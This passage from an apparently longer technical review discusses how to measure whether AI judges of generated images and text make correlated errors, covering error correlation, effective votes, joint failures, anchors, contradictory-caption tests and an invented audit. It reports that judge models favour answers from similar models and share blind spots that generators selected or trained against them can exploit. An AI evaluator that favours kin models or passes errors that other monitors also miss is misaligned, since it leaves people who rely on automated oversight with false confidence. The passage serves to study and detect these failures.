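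*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku et al., 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three human raters per image on drawing and editing tasks. Gemini ranked images about as consistently with people as people did with one another. Its best Kendall accuracy, roughly the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order, was 0.79. Gemini gave only scores, but people also marked which objects or regions were wrong. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to identify specific errors.

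*IGenBench* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check generated infographics. The judge and human annotators never disagreed about the order of items and disagreed about titles in 2.5% of cases. They disagreed most, in 12.1% of cases, about whether the graphics represented the data correctly, mainly because the judge passed subtle errors. A chart can look good with one bar at the wrong height, as a picture can with a cup on the wrong side of a plate.

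Results from a panel of several VLMs still need this kind of breakdown. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), three VLMs voted on which cultural values an image expresses. The panel agreed with people on 84.2% of decisions, but the test covered only 60 images, and the figure doesn't show whether the three models made the same mistakes. Literature searches found no study showing that VLM judges of generated images agree with one another more than with people.

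### When a second model agrees

Agreement between two models can even be a bad sign. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) studied how well VLMs pick the best image for a prompt, using 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries. Each prompt had three or four images, which people had already rated from 0 to 1 for how well they matched it. Seo measured how much higher the picked image's rating was than the average for that prompt, which is the rating random choice would get on average.

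| Picker and prompts | Number of prompts | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, all prompts | 300 | 0.039 |
| where SmolVLM2 picks the same image | 59 | −0.060 |
| where SmolVLM2 picks another image | 241 | 0.064 |
| where it picks the same image in all three orders | 121 | 0.141 |
| CLIP similarity, all prompts | 300 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all prompts | 300 | 0.097 |

When Qwen3-VL-4B and the smaller VLM SmolVLM2 agreed on an image, it was worse than a random one. Both models tend to choose images near the start of the list. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% for an even spread, and SmolVLM2 chose one of the first two 93% of the time. They could therefore agree without comparing the content of the images.

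SmolVLM2's choices were also worse than random, by 0.073, so its approval was by itself evidence against an image. Seo limits the finding to pairs with a weak second model. The order of the images may have added to the effect, because the usual order put the same generator first for most prompts.

Agreement with CLIP had the opposite effect. The gain was 0.099 where CLIP and Qwen3-VL-4B chose the same image, and −0.018 where they differed. CLIP has other serious blind spots, but it scores each image separately, so the order of the images cannot influence it.

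Repeating the choice with the images in different orders also exposed the error. Qwen3-VL-4B had a gain of 0.141 on prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders, and it did worse than random on the rest. The check was much less useful for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, which hardly favours the first image. On prompts where that model's choice changed with the order, its choices were still 0.068 better than random, so discarding them would mostly have removed good choices.

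## How to measure whether an evaluator is independent

Two evaluators make independent errors if knowing that one passed a wrong image gives no information about whether the other did. Researchers measure how far a pair or panel of evaluators departs from independence in several ways. Most of the results come from language models that judge text, so the methods apply to images better than the numbers do.

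### Agreement between scores

The simplest check is to see whether two evaluators give similar scores. *MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark for generating images from several reference images, reports positive correlations between GPT's and Gemini's scores and takes them as a sign that its criteria are well defined and consistent. But the scores would also correlate if both evaluators overlooked the same errors.

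*Vision2Code* (2026) shows that two judges can agree closely and still both miss errors. It tests models that write code to reproduce an image, and two VLM judges score the results. Their scores correlate at 0.936 across 4,845 outputs. In a further test on 71 reconstructions that both had rated highly, the judges missed errors in geometry, such as a shortened side of a trapezoid or a missing right-angle label. Finding shared errors requires comparing the judges' mistakes, which is only possible when the right answers are known.

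### Correlation between errors

The basic measurement for two image evaluators uses images that people have labelled as wrong. Each evaluator gets a list with a 1 for every image it passes and a 0 for every image it rejects. The correlation between the two lists is the ρ in the formula for false agreement given earlier.

The highest possible ρ depends on the miss rates p₁ and p₂, which makes it hard to compare across pairs. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide ρ by its maximum. With FA for the rate of false agreement, a positive correlation becomes

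$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max}} = \frac{FA - p_1 p_2}{\min(p_1, p_2) - p_1 p_2}$$

This is the share of the possible extra overlap that occurs. At miss rates of 30% and 20%, a ρ of 0.5 is about 65% of the maximum.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a different measure, κp, for models that answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so κp subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

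$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give option o on question x, and D is the set of questions. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

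$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities on the correct option and |O(x)| is the number of options. A κp of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

An older measure, error consistency, only records whether each model is right or wrong. If a picture shows four cats and one judge counts three while another counts five, error consistency treats them as agreeing, while κp treats them as disagreeing. Pass/fail verdicts have only one possible wrong answer, so the two measures are identical for them. Calculating κp requires the correct answers and, ideally, the models' probabilities.

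Goel and colleagues used κp to test whether judges favour similar models. Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing reference answers. The correlation between a judge's scores and the judged models' similarity to it was 0.84 on average. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a different model as judge may therefore not be enough to prevent favouritism.

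They also sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. κp was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised κp only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

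### The effective number of votes

For a panel, the average error correlation φ can be converted into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have equal variance, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)φ times what it would be with independent errors. The panel's average is then as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. As n grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so a panel with φ = 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 votes.

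Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine language models from seven developers made independent errors. For 1,000 sentence pairs, each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

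People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so difficulty could have produced some of the correlation. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. If difficulty alone explained the correlation, shuffling would have left it about the same, but it fell to 0.060. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

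Other teams have found similarly low numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two texts, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel that checked product data for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
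| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, several settings per model | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier judges come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the small open models' errors. After the adjustment, the correlation between the errors of all six frontier judges hardly changed on one benchmark (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels may still explain part of the correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error, and these cases make up a larger share of the counted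 errors when real errors are rare.

A panel with a higher number of effective votes isn't always more accurate. On the 400 pairs that all the judges answered, the mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges had 1.4 effective votes and were right 93.3% of the time. The formula for effective votes describes how precisely a panel's average is known and doesn't account for how good the individual judges are.

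Treating correlated votes as separate observations also makes evidence look stronger than it is. In one part of the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than the other. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all ten judges' votes separately, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

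The effective number also depends on what the panel has to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same collection of human labels as Kohli. Their 32 judges were worth about two votes when answers were counted only as right or wrong, and 2.3 to 3.8 people when the panel estimated how human opinion divides among the labels. In small panels, replacing at most two judges made the errors 25% to 56% more diverse and slightly improved accuracy. The search for replacements removed some of the most accurate judges because they made nearly the same mistakes as others on the panel.

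Model family is a poor guide to whether judges are independent. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But in Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, judges from the same family were less alike than judges from different families on one dataset and more alike on another.

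### When all models fail together

Pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the evaluators on a panel miss the same wrong image. Suppose three evaluators each miss half of the wrong images, and every pair misses a quarter of them together, so each pair's misses are uncorrelated. All three could still miss the same quarter of the wrong images, or there could be no wrong image that all three miss.

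Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models all failed on the same mathematics problem. They did so on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. For comparison, Chen used the correlations between pairs of models to predict this rate, with a standard statistical model that gives each language model a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and counts a low score as an error. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of problems. Fitting every pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

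The observed rate was thus about 2.5 times the prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). For pairs of models the prediction was accurate, and the gap widened as the group grew. Chen explains this by a small class of problems that defeat every model. If a share π of problems belongs to that class and each of m models otherwise fails independently with probability α, all of them fail at the rate

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

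With π = 5% and α = 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of problems and five models on 5.03%. Adding more models can't reduce the rate below 5%, and no method of choosing among their answers can be right on problems where all of them fail.

The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be between 3.0% and 8.1%. It also depends on the type of question. At least one model correctly answered each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because some models guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options, 10 of 79 questions had no correct answer from any model. For image evaluators, this suggests counting the wrong images that the entire panel passes, since an estimate based on the average correlation may be too low.

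### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

All of these measures require correct labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores can't replace them when the error is common to all evaluators. In their model, described earlier, a score is the image's quality q plus a common error c and parts that belong to the individual evaluator. For any number h that varies from image to image,

$$q + c = (q + h) + (c - h)$$

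Evaluators' scores alone can't distinguish a difference in quality from an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose every evaluator scores images with a spoon 0.2 higher. Those images may be better by 0.2, or the evaluators may all overrate them by 0.2. Reading the prompt can settle which, because it adds information from outside the scores. If the prompt says "no spoon", the evaluators share an error.

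An outside measure of quality, called an anchor, can supply this information, though it usually has errors of its own. If the anchor is human ratings and a rater scores an image too low, every evaluator appears to have overrated it, so the rater's mistake looks like an error the evaluators share.

Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are unrelated. Let r₁ and r₂ be two evaluators' scores, and let a₁ = q + η₁ and a₂ = q + η₂ be the anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂. Subtracting a different anchor from each score removes the quality, apart from constant offsets:

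$$r_1 - a_1 = c + u_1 - \eta_1, \qquad r_2 - a_2 = c + u_2 - \eta_2$$

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, and the individual errors u₁ and u₂ are also unrelated, the two differences share only c, so their covariance is exactly Var(c). In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, a single noisy anchor inflated the estimated error of the panel's average, while two anchors recovered the true value to within 0.002.

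The result depends heavily on how independent the anchors are. If they contain shares λ₁ and λ₂ of the evaluators' common error, the covariance becomes (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)Var(c). If both anchors contain half of that error, the estimate is only a quarter of the error's variance. If one anchor contains all of it, the estimate is zero, even if the other contains none. A second VLM from the same tradition is therefore a risky anchor. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

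Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows how to estimate the anchors' share of the error instead of assuming that it is zero. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, and uses three kinds of covariance: K between two judges, M₁ and M₂ between the judges and each anchor, and P between the anchors. The variance of true quality is then

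$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \frac{K P - M_1 M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}$$

and K − Var(q) is the variance of the common error. Suppose true quality has variance 1 and the common error 0.5, and the anchors contain 50% and 20% of that error. This gives K = 1.5, M₁ = 1.25, M₂ = 1.1 and P = 1.05, from which the formula recovers the correct value of 1. Assuming clean anchors would put the variance of the common error at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

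The method assumes that quality and the common error affect all judges equally. Sunkavalli tested this assumption on two real panels, three people who rated stories and six language models from six providers, and it failed on both. Using the formula on the language models anyway produced a correlation of 1.026, above the maximum possible value of 1. When judges and anchors both rate on a short scale, the shortest being pass/fail, the anchors' share of the error can't be estimated however many anchors there are.

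Two-anchor estimates can also require a lot of data. On a set of mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and estimated that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. For images, collecting careful human labels and counting errors directly is usually more practical. Rendered scenes with known objects and positions can provide a second check that doesn't depend on human perception.

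### A minimum that needs no labels

Logic can also serve as outside information. The number 61 can't be both below 72 and above it, so a model that labels both claims true has made an error, and we can tell without checking which claim is false. Gorbett and colleagues use this to find errors that two models share.

They pair each false claim with a true one that contradicts it, and present the two separately. A model that accepts the false claim either accepts both claims or accepts the false one and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both models accept both claims, both have certainly accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor:

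$$CF = P(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le FA$$

Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor, which can be computed without labels, is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer when there are no labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without labels or further assumptions. The only certain maximum is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

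One study tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. It compared verdicts based on the model's probability of answering "yes" with verdicts from a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With the share of accepted claims held equal, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers.

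On the four datasets with contradictory claims, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement between models' answers. Part of this came from the models' tendency to say yes, and with that tendency removed, the share was 30% to 78%. The floor accounts for less when a model answers consistently, even if it is consistently wrong. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor could establish only 2% to 11% without labels.

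Pairing different families lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed false agreement. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest would occur even if errors were independent, because each model is sometimes wrong. With a second type of probe, false agreement was even slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring the pair one plans to use makes more sense than choosing it by family.

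Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank claims that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, but on new datasets it did so only about 65% of the time. The detector worked as well using one model's activations as using both. A person who can review only some of the accepted claims could use such a ranking to choose which to check, but would need labels from the same kind of data to train the detector.

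### An audit of two image evaluators

In this invented example, people label images from one generator until they have found 400 wrong ones, each from a different prompt. Evaluator A passes 120 of these and evaluator B passes 100, so their miss rates are 30% and 25%. Of the 400 images, 70 pass both evaluators.

False agreement is 70/400 = 17.5%. With independent errors it would be 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. The correlation is

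$$\rho = \frac{0.175 - 0.075}{\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.50$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.60. This is 57% of the highest value possible at these miss rates. By the formula for effective votes, the two evaluators are worth 2/1.5, or about 1.3. κp on these images is also 0.50, since the evaluators give the same verdict on 80% of them and independent ones would do so on 60%. A fails 30 of the 100 wrong images that B passes, so it exposes 30% of B's misses.

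The correlation could arise because some errors are hard for any evaluator to detect. To check this, the auditors divide the images into 200 easy and 200 hard ones. They should base the division on something other than A's and B's verdicts, such as how long people take to find the error.

| Wrong images | A passes | B passes | Both pass | False agreement | If independent | ρ | B's misses exposed by A |
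|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 0.50 | 30% |
| 200 easy | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2% | 1% | 0.11 | 80% |
| 200 hard | 100 | 80 | 66 | 33% | 20% | 0.53 | 17.5% |

If difficulty explained the correlation, it would largely disappear within each group. It does among the easy images, where four joint misses are within the range expected by chance, but it stays near 0.53 among the hard ones. If errors were independent within each group, both evaluators would pass 42 images, or 10.5%. Difficulty therefore accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points by which false agreement exceeds 7.5%, leaving 7.

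A finer division might explain more. Suppose half of the hard images contain left/right errors, which A misses 86% of the time and B 76%, while in the other half A misses 14% of the errors and B 4%. Both evaluators would then pass 33% of the hard images, even if their misses were otherwise independent. In that case, left/right errors would be the blind spot they share. The auditors should therefore record what is wrong with each image as well as how hard the error is to see.

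The overall figures also depend on the mix of images. If 80% of the generator's wrong images were hard, rather than 50%, false agreement would be 26.8% with the same two evaluators. To estimate how often errors go unnoticed in use, the auditors have to weight the two groups by how often each occurs.

The audit should also include correct images, to measure how often an evaluator rejects them. An evaluator that passed images by coin toss would expose 50% of B's misses, more than A does, but it would also reject half of all correct images. If 40% of the generator's images are wrong, finding 400 wrong ones requires labeling about 1,000 images. The other 600 or so are correct and can be used for this measurement.

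Labelling mistakes can make the evaluators look more alike than they are. If 12 of the 400 images are actually correct and both evaluators rightly pass them, removing them lowers false agreement to 14.9% and ρ to 0.46, so it is worth having a second person check the images that both evaluators pass.

### Captions that cannot both be true

The consistency floor can be adapted to images by giving each evaluator the same image with two contradictory captions, one at a time. Suitable pairs include "exactly three cats" and "exactly four cats", "a cup left of a plate" and "a cup right of a plate", or "a plate with a spoon" and "a plate without a spoon". The word "exactly" is necessary because a picture of four cats also contains three.

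Suppose both evaluators pass both captions for 200 of 1,000 images. They then share at least 200 errors, which we can establish without anyone counting the cats in the images. The test takes little enough work to repeat for every prompt type and every new version of an evaluator.

Both captions can be false, unlike the claims in the original method. This happens if the image shows five cats, for instance. An evaluator that passes both is still wrong, but there are then more false captions than images, so the guaranteed rate of false agreement per false caption can be as low as about 11% in this example (200/1,800) instead of 20%. Ambiguous images are a bigger problem because people might accept either caption, for example when a fourth cat is half hidden behind a sofa. A person should check a sample for such images.

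The test suits evaluators that ignore the difference between the captions. CLIPScore gives "left" and "right" captions nearly the same score, so with a fixed pass mark it will usually pass both or fail both. The test should use the same pass mark as in practice, because a lower one makes the evaluator more lenient and raises the floor. If the evaluator only chooses the better of two captions, it never accepts both, so the floor is zero no matter how often it is wrong.

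Some blind spots produce flips, which the floor can't detect. Two evaluators that both tend to answer "three" would accept "exactly three" and reject "exactly four" for a picture of four cats. With negation, the result depends on the image. An evaluator that ignores "without" passes both captions when a spoon is visible, which counts towards the floor, and may fail both when there is none. A floor near zero is not evidence of independence, so the labelled audit is still needed.

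### Images selected or trained against the evaluator

An audit of randomly drawn images can underestimate shared errors in the images that users receive. In the example, B passes 25% of all wrong images. If A first removes every image it fails, 120 wrong ones remain, and B passes 70 of them, or 58%. If the two evaluators' errors were independent, B would still pass 25%.

Selecting images by A's graded score, or training the generator on it, can also make rare errors common. An error that appears in 1% of wrong images would appear only about four times among the 400 random ones, too few to measure. Bhatnagar's labels are a practical reason to check selected images by hand, since the VLM judge and the detector judge erred in opposite directions on images a VLM had picked.

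A full audit would therefore label three sets of images: random images, images chosen by A from as many samples as it will choose from in actual use, and images from a generator trained on A's score. Gorbett and colleagues' results don't cover the last two cases because their models judged fixed claims. The researchers expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has generated.

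### Changing only the encoder

The audit measures how much error A and B share, but it doesn't identify the cause. If both are built on CLIP, they may also have similar training data and the same scoring method. To isolate the encoder's contribution, one could retrain B with a different encoder while keeping the preference data, scoring method and training settings the same.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the new version, B′, also passes 100 of the 400 wrong images, but A passes only 45 of those 100. False agreement falls from 17.5% to 11.25%. Replacing the old encoder removes 6.25 of the 10 points above the independent level and leaves 3.75. If B′ had a different miss rate from B, the auditors would first have to adjust its pass mark, or a change in accuracy could look like a change in independence.

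Retraining alone can change an evaluator's errors, so the experiment also needs a version of B retrained with its original encoder and a new random seed. If that version shares about 70 misses with A, the change of encoder probably caused the drop to 45. Repeating the comparison with several encoders would show whether the result is specific to one of them.

The new encoder might change which errors B′ misses because it represents images differently, whether or not the two evaluators share it. Retraining A with the same new encoder tests this. If A′ and B′ again share about 70 misses at the same miss rates, sharing an encoder causes the overlap. If they share only about 45, the old encoder had a particular weakness that the new one lacks.

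The same approach works for a generator and its evaluator. One would train two generators that differ only in their text encoder, as the Mamoda2.5 team did, and two evaluators that differ only in the same way, then have people label the images. The formula given earlier for models that judge their own images would then be used to compare each evaluator's miss rates on the two generators' wrong images. The result would measure how much the shared encoder adds to undetected errors.
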